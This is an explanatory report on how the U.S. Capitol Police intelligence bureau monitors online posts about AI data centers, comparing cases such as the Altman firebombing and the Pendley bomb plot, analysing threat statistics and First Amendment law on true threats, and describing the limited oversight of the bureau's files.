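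Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the firebombing, according to Barr. Moreno-Gama was in custody by then, so someone else must have fired. Because Altman is famous, the shooting alone doesn't show that the shooter had a grievance about AI, let alone about data centers.

Nothing in the federal court papers connects the firebombing to Congress. Villalobos said the people on the list were from companies and investment firms, and she mentioned no legislators. Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney in San Francisco, came closest to linking the attack to government when he promised to treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Neither federal charge he announced requires proof of such an aim.

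### Seth Pendley's plot

Seth Pendley did want to attack a data center. The FBI began investigating him in January 2021, after a member of the public reported his posts on MyMilitia, a forum for militia groups, in which he hinted at a dangerous "experiment." Later that month he began exchanging encrypted messages with an informant, who passed them to the FBI. He told the informant that he wanted to use plastic explosives against Amazon's data centers and thought he could knock out about 70 percent of the internet. He also drew a map of an Amazon site in Ashburn, Virginia.

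The informant offered to help him get explosives and introduced him to a supposed supplier, who was an undercover FBI employee. On April 8, 2021, in Fort Worth, Texas, the employee gave him fake bombs and showed him how to set them off. Agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car.

The devices could not explode, so nobody at the data center was in danger that day. It is hard to know whether Pendley could have found real explosives without the informant's help, but he had chosen the target and drawn the map. He pleaded guilty in June 2021 to attempting to destroy a building with an explosive, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison that October. Moreno-Gama's explosives charge is under the same federal law.

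Pendley wanted to destroy Amazon's servers because he believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used them, and he hoped to hurt an "oligarchy" that he thought was running the country. He expected the government to react so harshly that other Americans would rise up against it. His reasons had nothing to do with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after his sentencing, and the big fights over AI data centers came later. He wasn't protesting a data center near his home either, since he lived in Texas and planned to bomb one in Virginia.

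His claim that he was at the Capitol on January 6 is the only personal link to Congress in the three cases. That riot was over a presidential election and was separate from the plot he admitted.

### How the cases compare

| | Gibson shooting | Altman firebombing | Pendley plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A city councilor's home | An AI executive's home and company | An Amazon data center |
| Apparent grievance | A local data center | Extinction through AI | The federal government |
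| Evidence of motive | A three-word note | A long document attributed to the suspect | His own messages and recorded conversations |
| Legal position | No known arrest | Not guilty plea; no verdict as of July 2026 | Guilty plea; 10 years in prison |
| Link to Congress | None known | None in the federal court papers | At the Capitol on January 6 |

Only the Gibson shooting closely fits the bureau's stated subject, but it is also the case with the least proof, because nobody knows who did it. Pendley's guilt is certain, but he targeted a data center only because of the customers he thought it had. An analyst could learn something from his plot about protecting data centers, since explosives do the same damage whatever the bomber believes, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a town's anger over a building project might turn violent.

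Moreno-Gama's alleged motive is the only one of the three that is plainly about AI. People who fear human extinction and people who worry about their water supply may oppose the same building, but they want different things and tend to blame different people. A zoning board can move or cancel a project, which might satisfy the neighbors but could do very little for someone who believes that OpenAI will soon cause human extinction.

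Gibson's case matters most to local officials, who make the zoning decisions and often live near the people those decisions anger. A member of Congress could become a target in the same way by supporting a project at home or voting on a national data center law.

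## How does the bureau look for threats in what people post online?

Satkalmi told the Combating Terrorism Center in 2023 that his office's analysts search public sources and that members' offices forward the threatening messages they receive. The Capitol Police hope one of these sources would warn them before someone angry about a data center attacked a member of Congress.

The force depends on online material partly because it is spread thin. It protects 535 members and their families across the country, and in 2023 it had two field offices outside Washington, in Tampa and San Francisco. An analyst in Washington can read a post from Indianapolis within minutes, but would usually know much less about its author than a local officer would.

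### How analysts search

GAO found that before January 6, the Capitol Police got public posts by searching the web by hand, receiving them from other agencies and using open-source analysis tools. These tools can search several platforms at once and capture posts automatically. Social media companies did not send posts directly to the police, although Facebook and Parler sent some to the FBI.

"Open source" information can include material that people have to pay for. Under federal guidance from 2017, which GAO cites, information is publicly available if people can subscribe to it or buy it. An analyst could therefore use a commercial data service and still describe the result as open-source intelligence.

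Before January 6, analysts' leaders had told them to stop searching on their own initiative, and the guidance on handling open sources was "very ambiguous," according to POGO. By 2023, Satkalmi described the work as proactive, which gives analysts a reason to read about a subject before anyone has reported a threat.

The written rules were old at the time of the attack. The inspector general's recommendations, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) published, cite procedures from 2009 and 2010, including one on reporting trends in suspicious activity. The inspector general also recommended formal training requirements for the section that assesses threats. The force presumably has newer rules, since it has closed all the recommendations from that series of reviews. But neither Manger nor Satkalmi has explained in his public accounts of the work what those rules let an analyst search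 for.

Satkalmi said the force was acquiring more tools to broaden its view of possible threats. He didn't name the products or their vendors. Some agencies considered details of how they obtained threat information sensitive, so GAO left those details out of its public study. Purchasing records might identify the vendors.

It is also unclear how long the bureau keeps what it copies. The force checks new reports against its older files, so it must keep searchable case records. Neither official said when it deletes them, or what happens to a post that an analyst copies if no one opens a case. Once a post appears in a note sent to fusion centers, deleting the bureau's copy wouldn't remove the other copies. Agencies can also keep too little. GAO could not review every search from before January 6, partly because some of the people who did them had left and their agencies had not kept their records.

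### Did analysts search for criticism or for violence?

Nobody has published the search terms behind the data center note, so it is unclear whether the bureau looked for criticism of data centers or only for violent language about them. Boguslaw and Klippenstein write that the bureau monitors critical content "looking for potential threats," but an analyst could do that with a narrow search or a very broad one.

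The analyst might search narrowly for "data center" together with words like "shoot" or "bomb," or more broadly by reading whatever people were posting about data centers and keeping the violent posts. Either method could have turned up the two posts quoted from the note, since both mention violence.

Even a narrow search brings in posts from some ordinary critics. A search for "data center" and "kill" would return posts from people who want to kill a zoning proposal, and someone has to read those posts to rule them out. But it would leave out most people complaining about their electricity bills, whose posts a broad search would put in front of a police analyst.

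GAO's account of the federal guidance helps explain why posts that call for no action can still end up in a police document. When an analyst can't tell whether a threat is credible, agencies may still share it in "situational awareness" reports so that others can plan. Sharing makes more sense for a particular event next week than for a stranger's angry comment that mentions no date or place.

### What happens to a report

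Reports to the Protective Intelligence Operations Center cover much more than threats. Manger told senators in December 2024 that they include unusual communications, people approaching members, suspicious packages, financial crimes and employees who leave on bad terms. They also include "demonstration activity," so a plan to protest a data center at a member's office could be reported to the operations center even if nobody had threatened anyone.

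Suppose a man emails his representative that she will "pay for this" if a data center goes up next to his house, and her staff report the email. A specialist at the center finds his file or opens one, then follows up with her staff.

The type of report determines which investigative section gets the case. Unless the center closes the case after a supervisor reviews it, investigators gather information from other sources and note facts that make the man more or less worrying. Manger gave no examples, but a recent gun purchase would presumably make the man more worrying, and a calm explanation from him might make him less so. Investigators also look for events that could change his behavior, which would here include the vote on the project.

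Investigators can file the case and monitor it, interview the man themselves, or ask someone else to watch him or step in. Manger also listed administrative and civil measures, treatment for mental illness or addiction, legal action and confinement. The case may therefore not end in an arrest, and if investigators only monitor it, the man might never know about it.

Investigators can also obtain records that the public cannot see. A subpoena can make a company hand over, for example, records that help identify an anonymous user. The force has hired lawyers and lent them to the Justice Department to prosecute threats to Congress. In 2025 these lawyers consulted with agents on 875 cases and worked on 1,705 subpoenas, according to the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026). The force didn't say how many of the subpoenas were meant to identify anonymous users.

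Agents have little time for each case. Manger said each agent handled nearly 500 cases a year on average, or about two new cases every working day. CBS News reported that in 2021 the Threat Assessment Section had one analyst to help its agents, while the Secret Service had five analysts for every two agents. The force has since hired more people, but it also has far more cases.

Manger called the center a work in progress in 2024, so some of these steps may have changed. In July 2026, the U.S. Capitol Police advertised for a manager to help run it, and receiving and sorting threats was still one of the center's main jobs. Applicants needed experience finding patterns across criminal records, public records and other sources. The manager would also oversee contractors who support the work.

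### How many cases there are

A threat assessment case concerns a statement, behavior or communication that worries the force and is directed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol complex. It doesn't have to contain a threat. The force investigated 14,938 of these cases in 2025:

| Year | Threat assessment cases | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,613 | |
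| 2021 | 9,625 | +12% |
| 2022 | 7,501 | −22% |
| 2023 | 8,008 | +7% |
| 2024 | 9,474 | +18% |
| 2025 | 14,938 | +58% |

Cases rose 58 percent in 2025, a much bigger jump than any other in the table, but the danger to members may not have risen as much. Jeanita Mitchell, then an acting assistant chief, said outreach to congressional offices was producing more reports. The center that takes those reports had opened only the year before. If staff now report messages they would once have deleted, the number of cases will rise even if people aren't sending more of them. The force also thinks a false sense of anonymity encourages people to make threats online. It hasn't estimated how much of the increase comes from each cause.

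Comparisons with earlier years are even harder because the published counts differ. Capitol Police investigated fewer than 4,000 threats in 2017, according to *Capitol Police chief denies baseless claim its officers are spying* (Balsamo and Merchant, 2022). But in July 2017 the House sergeant at arms reported about 950 threatening communications in the first six months of the year, and 902 in all of 2016 (Fortune, 2017). CBS News' *Capitol Police lacked resources amid threat surge, report finds* gives still lower numbers from the inspector general, with 171 "threat cases" in 2017 and 586 in 2020.

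These officials can't all have been counting the same thing. The inspector general may have counted only cases with a real threat. If so, those cases made up about 7 percent of the official total of 8,613 in 2020, and the rest were less serious.

In May 2021 the U.S. Capitol Police announced that threats against members were up 107 percent on 2020. The total for all of 2021 was only 12 percent higher than the year before. Threats may have fallen after a very bad start to the year, or the two figures may measure different things. Either way, readers need to know what a percentage from the force measures before they rely on it.

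None of the totals is a count of posts about data centers. The force publishes no breakdown by subject, and a case has to involve Congress, so a threat to a city councilor over zoning would not normally become a case. Analysts can also copy a post without anyone opening a case. The yearly totals end before the note. The force usually publishes its count in January, so the 2026 count should come out in early 2027.

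The bureau could probably count the reports that mention data centers. Satkalmi said in 2023 that he hoped to sort the force's reports by tactics, ideology and motivation. If his analysts now do that, they could check whether data centers come up more often than they did a year ago. That comparison would be better evidence of a trend than two quoted posts, even if the numbers were tiny.

### Why violent talk hides real danger

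Satkalmi's main difficulty is how common violent language has become. He compared it to a rising tide that hides hazards a swimmer could see and avoid at low tide. When everyone is angry, he said, a threat doesn't stand out, and people no longer know what to report.

This weakens both of the bureau's sources, because analysts have more violent posts to read, and the public and congressional staff may ignore a message that would have shocked them ten years earlier. Satkalmi thought security agencies already knew the warning signs fairly well. The National Counterterrorism Center, a federal office that analyzes terrorist threats, publishes a guide to dozens of these signs. He said the hard part was finding the person who showed them, and he mentioned a man who took a baseball bat to a congressional office in Virginia and the attack on Nancy Pelosi's husband.

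He also said that many of these people are hard to classify. Some dislike the government and decide to act without a coherent ideology. Searching by grievance could miss them, because a person who ends up attacking a politician may have posted about data centers once and about twenty other things that week.

Even a very good search tool can flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. In an invented example, 100,000 people post hostile messages, and 5 of them mean to act. The tool flags 4 of the 5, misses the other, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the remaining 99,995 people, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,004 people flagged, only 4, or about 1 in 250, are dangerous.

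At the workload Manger described, checking those 1,000 false alarms would take two agents a year. A screen that flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless people would still produce 100 false alarms and 4 real ones. The software in this example is already unrealistically accurate. False alarms outnumber real ones mostly because attackers are so rare.

The bureau can look further into the people it flags, and investigators are supposed to separate the 4 attackers from the 1,000 people who were never going to hurt anyone by weighing the facts. But that means police take a closer look at all 1,000. A stricter screen would spare many of them but would probably miss more attackers. Officials who remember January 6 will tend to prefer false alarms to missed attacks, which is understandable, though much of the harm from false alarms falls on other people.

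Nobody knows the real numbers for data centers, and the example leaves out attackers who never post at all. The example also applies less to tips, because a person who reports a message has usually noticed something unusual about it or its author. That gives investigators better odds of finding a real threat than searching through everyone who is angry. The FBI learned about Seth Pendley from such a tip. Helping local officials report threats would therefore probably do more good than having analysts read more comments about data centers.

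### The 2022 dispute over people who met lawmakers

The biggest public dispute over the force's online research was about people who hadn't threatened anyone. On January 24, 2022, Politico reported that the intelligence division had quietly begun to examine the backgrounds of people who met with lawmakers, including their social media feeds. Political Wire quoted Politico's description of the practice as controversial when police did not suspect the people of a crime.

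Politico based its reporting on three people familiar with the work and on internal documents, according to Tampa Free Press' *Capitol Police Is Surveilling Americans’ Social Media Feeds*. In those documents, Julie Farnam, then the division's acting director, told analysts to run "background checks" on lawmakers' donors and associates. She also told them to search for a lawmaker's political opponents, to see whether they or their followers planned to attend or disrupt an event. Analysts also looked at donors' real estate records. Some analysts were uneasy enough to raise the matter with the inspector general, according to Raw Story's *Capitol police scrutinizing social media and backgrounds*.

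The instruction about opponents is the most troubling part. It has a security reason, since a hostile crowd can be dangerous, but it also had police researching people because they opposed an elected official. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that people were being scrutinized merely for exercising their right to petition members of Congress. The police replied that they used public information, "just like journalists," though the comparison is limited because journalists can't arrest people.

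Seven House Republicans wrote to the congressional security agencies the next day to complain. More than 30 people signed another letter asking for a House committee to investigate, according to Fronteras Desk's *Biggs, Lesko sign letter seeking review of Capitol police surveillance practice*.

The Hill's *Capitol Police IG to investigate GOP spying claims* describes Manger's detailed letter answering the seven. He wrote that the force had prepared security assessments for lawmakers' events since 2006, at the request of a lawmaker's office or a sergeant at arms. He said officers used only public sources and had never researched members or "intentionally researched staff." He denied that they ran criminal background checks for this purpose, compiled a "dossier" on anyone or stored the information in a searchable database. Politico stood by its story.

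Some of the disagreement was over words. Manger accepted that the force looked up public information about events but denied that this amounted to spying or a criminal background check. Representative Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, accused him of "playing word games." Armstrong argued that most of what goes into a background check is public, and that gathering it about people without a reason is spying. His argument also applies to the posts in the data center note.

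Several congressional offices told Politico that they had not known how much scrutiny was involved, while the force said it acted on request. Both accounts could be true if a sergeant at arms made some of the requests, or if an office asked for help with security without realizing that analysts would look up its guests.

Balsamo and Merchant say the claim that officers were acting as politically driven spies is baseless. That word fits one related accusation well. In November 2021 an officer found Representative Troy Nehls's office open, went in and photographed a whiteboard that mentioned body armor. Nehls accepted that the officer could enter but objected to the photograph, and he claimed without evidence that Speaker Nancy Pelosi was using the police against him. But "baseless" is a poor description of Politico's reporting, which relied on internal documents, and the force confirmed that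 it did research of this general kind.

The Federalist reported that Manger asked the inspector general to review whether the assessments were "legal, necessary, and appropriate." Michael Bolton, the inspector general at the time, told lawmakers he had taken up the investigation, according to a House aide quoted by The Hill.

No result of the review Manger requested appears to have been published. In July 2023 Bolton's successor, Ron Russo, told a House subcommittee that his office had reviewed "the processes of the Intelligence and Interagency Coordination Division." It is unclear from his testimony, printed in the Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the U.S. Capitol Police Office of Inspector General* (2024), whether this was the same review. The office had only just begun to publish its reports, and two were available at the time.

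It has released many more reports since. The U.S. Capitol Police's *OIG Reports*, which lists those released by April 2026, includes reviews of the field offices, career progression and the training bureau, all of which Russo mentioned in the same opening statement. The list includes no report from 2022 or 2023 with a title about the intelligence division or about checks on people who met lawmakers.

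## When does an angry post about data centers become a crime?

The First Amendment protects a great deal of violent talk about politicians, but it doesn't protect true threats or incitement. A true threat is a statement conveying that the speaker seriously means to commit unlawful violence. Incitement roughly means urging people to break the law right away when they are likely to do it.

### Real threats and exaggeration

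In August 1966, at a rally near the Washington Monument, an 18-year-old named Watts told a small discussion group that he would refuse the draft. If the Army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J." An Army counterintelligence investigator in the group reported the remark, and a jury convicted Watts of threatening President Lyndon B. Johnson.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969). The justices called Watts's remark political hyperbole, noting that he made it during a political debate, that it was conditional on an event he had sworn would never happen, and that his listeners had laughed.

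More than fifty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court added a requirement about the speaker's state of mind in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In some he hinted that he was watching her, and in one he told her to die. The justices threw out his conviction because Colorado had required prosecutors to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

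Prosecutors now have to prove that the words, in context, conveyed a real possibility of violence to the people who received them. They must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *James Comey's case will play out in a murky area* (2026) explains that prosecutors don't have to prove he planned to carry out the threat.

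The court chose recklessness as a compromise. Requiring prosecutors to prove that a speaker wanted to frighten someone would let more dangerous people go free, while requiring no proof of his state of mind would make more people afraid to say lawful things. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for a single remark. In her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, she worried that a student could go to prison for sending a classmate violent song lyrics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented because she thought the standard was too high. She would have kept the reasonable-person test because it already takes context into account.

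### Calls for violence

The incitement test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader. At a filmed rally in Ohio, he said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Under its test, the government can't punish a speaker for advocating violence or arguing that it's justified unless he is trying to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

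The U.S. Supreme Court applied that test to much more menacing words in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants to press civil rights demands. Charles Evers, an NAACP official, warned several hundred people in April 1969 that if anyone was caught in the "racist stores," "we're gonna break your damn neck." The merchants sued and won damages.

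The justices reversed. They admitted that listeners might have thought Evers was trying to create a fear of violence. But his speeches were mostly appeals for unity, the trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speech, and nothing except the speeches suggested that he had authorized any. They wrote that if violence had followed, whether he was responsible for it would have been "a substantial question."

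The ruling for Evers doesn't protect everyone who says "do this and we'll hurt you." He was defending a civil suit for damages, and the court mainly considered whether he had incited others. Today, a prosecutor could ask whether a similar speech was a true threat to a frightened shopper who heard it.

### The federal laws on threats

Two federal laws matter most for the posts in the note. One, section 115 of the criminal code, protects federal officials, including members of Congress, and their immediate families. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *8.15 Threatening to Assault, Kidnap, or Murder a United States Official*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant threatened to assault, kidnap or murder the official, and intended either to interfere with or intimidate the official at work or to retaliate for official acts. That intent is harder to prove than recklessness.

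The other law, section 875(c), makes it a crime to send across state lines a threat to kidnap or injure any person. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the U.S. Code's *Interstate communications*. The section doesn't specify a state of mind, but *Counterman* requires prosecutors to prove recklessness, as Reason's *Whatever Evidence the DOJ Has Against James Comey* (2026) points out.

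Section 875(c) doesn't require the victim to be a federal official, so it can cover threats to a city councilor like Ron Gibson. Federal prosecutors have used it against James Lawhorn, an Alaska man accused of sending more than 20 threatening messages about a Michigan mayor, according to CBS News' *Alaska man accused by feds of threatening, stalking Michigan mayor*. But it covers only threats against people, so a threat to wreck an empty data center would have to be prosecuted under another law.

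States have their own laws against threats. On April 17, 2026, deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a 22-year-old over alleged Facebook threats against a data center developer. The district attorney expected to charge him with making criminal threats, a felony, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The county didn't release the text of the alleged threats, so the public can't compare them with the posts in the note.

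The case of Bradley Whaley, a 67-year-old from Washington state, is much clearer. In March 2025 he repeatedly phoned the office of Representative Dan Newhouse. He told a staffer that he would drive to Washington, D.C., "kick down your door" and attack the congressman and his staff. In his last call he said he would "slit his throat." Officers arrested him and found a loaded handgun in his car, according to Edelman's *Skagit Valley man who threatened members of Congress sentenced in federal court*.

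Whaley pleaded guilty to making an interstate threat and got six months in prison. His lawyer said Whaley had been very drunk and had given his name on every call because he didn't think of the calls as serious threats. The gun made him more frightening, but prosecutors wouldn't have needed it to prove the crime.

Here is how his calls compare with the two posts, as far as the quoted words go:

| | "Thousands more rounds" post | "Shoot up the senate" post | Whaley's calls |
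|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Officials, as "you" | Apparently other users | The congressman's staff |
| Target | Whoever votes for data centers | Politicians in general, and the Senate | Newhouse and his staff |
| Stated intention | "We" will turn to violence | None | He will attack them himself |
| Condition | If the votes continue | None | None |

### The post about "thousands more rounds"

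This post is much closer to a crime than the other one. The user predicted violence, included themselves in it and mentioned ammunition, apparently after a shooting.

The condition "if you keep voting for data centers" helps the user less than Watts's condition helped him. Watts had sworn that his condition would never be met, while officials were certain to keep voting on data centers. The user's wording also resembles a threat meant to make an official change a vote. If the user meant members of Congress, prosecutors could use it as evidence of intent to intimidate them under section 115.

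But the user named no official, date or place. "You" could mean any of the thousands of people who might vote on a data center, and the line "we will all begin returning to the early days of American freedom" is closer to a speech about revolution than to a plan.

A court dismissed interstate threat charges against a defendant named Baker, who had posted and emailed violent sexual fantasies, because his messages were similarly vague. The court, quoted on a page hosted by Stanford, found no "unequivocal, unconditional and specific expression of intention" to injure anyone immediately, and considered the group of possible victims too vague. But that ruling is older than *Counterman*, and a court today could take a stricter view of a conditional threat.

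Prosecutors would probably find the user's state of mind easier to prove than the threat itself, because someone who writes about "more rounds" just after a shooting must realize that an official could find it frightening. A trial would mostly be about whether a reasonable reader would take the post as a serious threat or as a rant. Incitement would be a weak charge, because the user didn't urge anyone to act soon.

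A conviction on the quoted words alone seems unlikely. But the post would look much more like a true threat if the user had sent it to Gibson the morning after the shooting, or had added an official's address or the date of the next vote. If the user turned out to be the person who shot at Gibson's door, the words "where this comes from" would be close to a confession.

### The post about the Senate

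The second user expressed an opinion about other people's violence. Calling threats against politicians "logical" is advocacy of the kind *Brandenburg* protects. The user's preference that shooters attack the Senate, which they "would rather" see than an attack on a high school, is ugly, but it doesn't amount to a plan.

American courts haven't always been so tolerant. In *Watts*, Justice William O. Douglas listed earlier cases under the law on threats to the president. In a 1917 case, the defendant had said that President Wilson "ought to be killed" and that he would do it himself if he had the chance. The second user didn't go that far. Douglas cited these cases as a warning and called suppressing speech "an old, old device" of the police.

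Avoiding the words "I will" doesn't always protect a speaker from prosecution, however. One message in the Lawhorn case reads "This mayor needs to be killed now," which doesn't state an intention either. Prosecutors still charged Lawhorn, but they allege that he sent a series of messages about one mayor over six days, some by phone or through a city website. He hasn't been convicted, and a court may decide that some of the messages were lawful.

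Sending an abusive message directly to its target isn't always a crime either. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* quotes a voicemail in which the caller said, "You all deserve premature early death for what you're doing." That is horrible to hear, but the caller didn't say anyone would harm them.

For the second post to become a true threat, the user would need to say something like "I'm going to do it," or send the remark to a senator in a way that made it sound like a warning. It could become incitement if someone had just announced that he was outside the Capitol with a gun and the user replied by urging him to go in.

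### Was the police view right?

Boguslaw and Klippenstein report that the police considered neither post actionable. That view is plainly right about the second post and defensible about the first, though a cautious officer might have wanted to know who wrote that one before deciding.

The reporters give the conclusion but not the reasons for it. The bureau may have thought that the posts were lawful, that no one could identify who wrote them, or that the first user was talking about city officials, whom the Capitol Police doesn't protect.

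### Why police can read posts that aren't crimes

Prosecutors need probable cause to charge someone with a felony and proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. An officer generally needs neither to read a public post, because courts don't usually treat that as a search. The cases above limit what speech the government can punish, but they don't restrict which posts an officer can read. Officers need more legal authority for more intrusive steps, and usually need a warrant to read private messages.

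The standard is lower for a practical reason. The first post doesn't contain the facts that would settle the question about it, so someone would have to find out who wrote it, whom it was meant for and whether the author was near Indianapolis that night.

The Secret Service described this kind of work after a grand jury indicted Shannon Mathre, an Ohio man accused of threatening to kill Vice President JD Vance. Agents had followed the matter for several months and considered "his actions and behavior" as well as what he said, according to *Ohio man charged with Vance death threat amid rising US political violence* (Maher, 2026). Mathre's lawyer calls the charge "a farce."

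The case of Daniel Verbanec, a 47-year-old Montana man, is better evidence for looking early, because it began when the Capitol Police told the FBI in January 2025 that he had made violent threats on X against Representative Jim Jordan. When agents contacted him, he said the government was trying to kidnap and kill him and his family. That October he went to the Montana Capitol and demanded to see the governor, whom he accused of trying to kill his family. Police escorted him out and warned the governor's security team. He later pleaded guilty to threatening a federal official and got 14 months in prison, according to KBZK's *Bozeman man sentenced to 14 months in prison for threatening elected officials*.

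A man who had made threats online later turned up at a government building looking for a politician, and early contact from federal agencies hadn't stopped him. He told agents that the FBI had already spoken to him about threats against Senator Jon Tester, and that the Secret Service had contacted him about threats against President Joe Biden. It is unclear whether the police at the Montana Capitol knew about any of this or just dealt well with an agitated man who wouldn't leave.

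Supporters of early monitoring can also argue that threats silence people. After its leaders received threats, Emporia, Kansas, moved two commission meetings online in August 2026 and dropped public comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Residents who had threatened nobody lost their chance to speak. If police had found whoever made the threats sooner, the meetings might have gone ahead as usual, though there is no sign that reading more public posts would have identified them.

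### Does being watched deter lawful speech?

In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court made prosecutors prove recklessness because people might otherwise hold back lawful speech. A speaker may not know where the legal line is, may fear that the courts will get it wrong, or may not want to pay for a lawyer.

However, they were reasoning about how people usually behave, and they were writing about prosecution. An analyst reading your post is much less serious than a prosecutor charging you, so it should deter each person less. But it can affect far more people, and no rule like the one in *Counterman* keeps someone who was only careless out of an intelligence note.

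Watts's case shows that the two can't be kept completely apart. The government prosecuted him because an investigator was listening to young people argue about politics. He won, but only after a felony conviction and more than two and a half years. Anyone in that discussion group who heard what happened to him had good reason to say less next time.

The current prosecution of James Comey, the former FBI director, raises the same worry. Prosecutors have charged him with threatening President Trump by posting a photo of seashells that spelled "86 47." "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. In July 2026 Comey's lawyers argued that a trial would punish protected speech even if the jury acquitted him, according to CBS News' *Comey asks judge to drop case over seashells Instagram post*. According to Reason, it is implausible that a reasonable person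 would see a murder threat in the shells, while the Los Angeles Times piece places the case in a legal gray area. In late October, Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, thought it might well go to trial. Because prosecutors treated the photo as a threat, someone angry about a data center has some reason to wonder how officials would read a post about "fighting" the county board.

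Sotomayor warned that juries are more likely to perceive a threat when the speaker has unusual views or belongs to a minority whose way of talking the jurors don't know. Analysts could make the same mistake. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone is bound to write about death a lot, but may be peaceful.

Douglas went further than the rest of the court in *Brandenburg*, writing that all matters of belief should be beyond "the probings of investigators." That view would be hard to apply to a post like the first one, where the belief and the possible threat are in the same sentence.

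None of this measures how many people have stopped posting about data centers because they think police are reading. Opponents kept protesting after the note came out and won the pause vote in Indianapolis, so any deterrent effect hasn't silenced the movement. But if someone deleted an angry but lawful post because they were worried about the police, it wouldn't show up in the news or at a council meeting.

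## Who can inspect or challenge the bureau's work?

Police are allowed to read public posts that aren't crimes, so the main check on the bureau is inspection of its files. Several bodies in Congress can inspect them, but the public mostly can't, even people who suspect the bureau has written about them.

### The overseers in Congress

The Capitol Police Board supervises the force directly. Its voting members are the House and Senate sergeants at arms and the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings. The police chief is a non-voting member. The Board appoints the chief and can remove him at any time. Its legal purpose is to "oversee and support" the force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Capitol Police* (2023), a background paper for lawmakers.

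Those two jobs can conflict because the sergeants at arms rely on the bureau's work to protect members, so they have reason to want more of it. In *Testimony of the Honorable Karen H. Gibson*, Gibson, then the Senate sergeant at arms and the Board's chair, praised the force's "highly competent" intelligence work. House Republicans have proposed making the Board send its meeting notes to the committees that oversee it, according to POGO's *Congress’s Duty*. They also wanted to address the conflict of interest created by the chief's seat on the Board.

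The main committees that oversee the force are House Administration and Senate Rules and Administration. The appropriations committees control its money and attach instructions to it. A 2004 secrecy law limits what the force can release, but it doesn't stop members or committees from getting information about operations that affect the House or Senate, as Roll Call's *You Can't FOIA the Capitol Police* (2014) explains. A committee could therefore ask for the whole data center note, the search terms used for it and the list of recipients.

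Committee members decide whether to ask about the bureau's work, and they are among the people it protects. Since January 6, they have mostly pressed for better intelligence. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-528*, Senator Amy Klobuchar, who then chaired the Senate committee, credited the force with "creating a centralized intelligence bureau." Committees also spend time on other subjects, and in November 2024, Loudermilk (2024), who chaired the House committee's oversight panel, wrote to ask the chief how the force decides on promotions.

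The inspector general can audit the force and investigate complaints, but the Board appoints the inspector general and has controlled what the public sees. In late 2017 the Board labeled all the inspector general's audits, investigation reports and annual work plans "security information," which barred the office from publishing them, as Wilkins (2024) explained for a federal appeals court in *Leopold v. Manger*. Appropriators later told the office to post its reports except where disclosure could harm security, privacy or police work, and it eventually began to do so. Daniel Schuman, a transparency advocate, welcomed the progress but said the office wasn't disclosing the reports fully, according to FEDagent's *U.S. Capitol Police Start Posting Reports Online Amid Transparency Push*.

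GAO is more independent because it answers to Congress rather than the Board, but it studies the force only occasionally. The Congressional Research Service lists GAO's work on January 6, its 2017 review of the Board, and its 2008 review of the force's management.

| Body | What it can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Capitol Police Board | The force's records | Whatever security information the Board agrees to release |
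| House and Senate committees | Records they ask for or subpoena | Hearings, letters and reports, if members choose |
| Inspector general | Records needed for audits and investigations | Some reports, with sensitive material left out |
| GAO | Records needed for a particular study | Usually a public report without sensitive details |

A member of the public can complain to the force's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates alleged misconduct by employees. But the office reports directly to the chief, according to the U.S. Capitol Police. It also isn't much use to someone who doesn't know what an analyst wrote.

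### Why the public can't just ask for the files

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from an executive agency, such as the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and sue if the agency refuses. Agencies can withhold many records, but if sued they must justify doing so to a judge. The act does not apply to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains, and the Capitol Police is part of the legislative branch. In its standard refusal, reproduced on MuckRock's *United States Capitol Police*, the force states that it is not an "agency" under the act.

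The Privacy Act uses FOIA's definition of an agency, so it doesn't cover the Capitol Police either. It lets people ask an executive agency for its records about them. It also forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is pertinent to authorized law enforcement work. The law enforcement exception is broad, and the FBI has exempted many of its files from personal access requests. Still, a protester can sue the FBI over such a record but has no equivalent claim under the act against the Capitol Police bureau.

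The 2004 law adds a restriction specific to the Capitol Police on releasing information that is "sensitive with respect to" policing, protection, intelligence and several other subjects relating to Congress, according to the text in Justia's *Release of security information* (2021). The force can release it only if the Board decides that doing so won't endanger the Capitol or anyone the force protects. The Board must first consult other police officials, security experts and the relevant committees. It can also write regulations to carry out the law if both oversight committees approve, according to FindLaw's *Release of security information* (2024).

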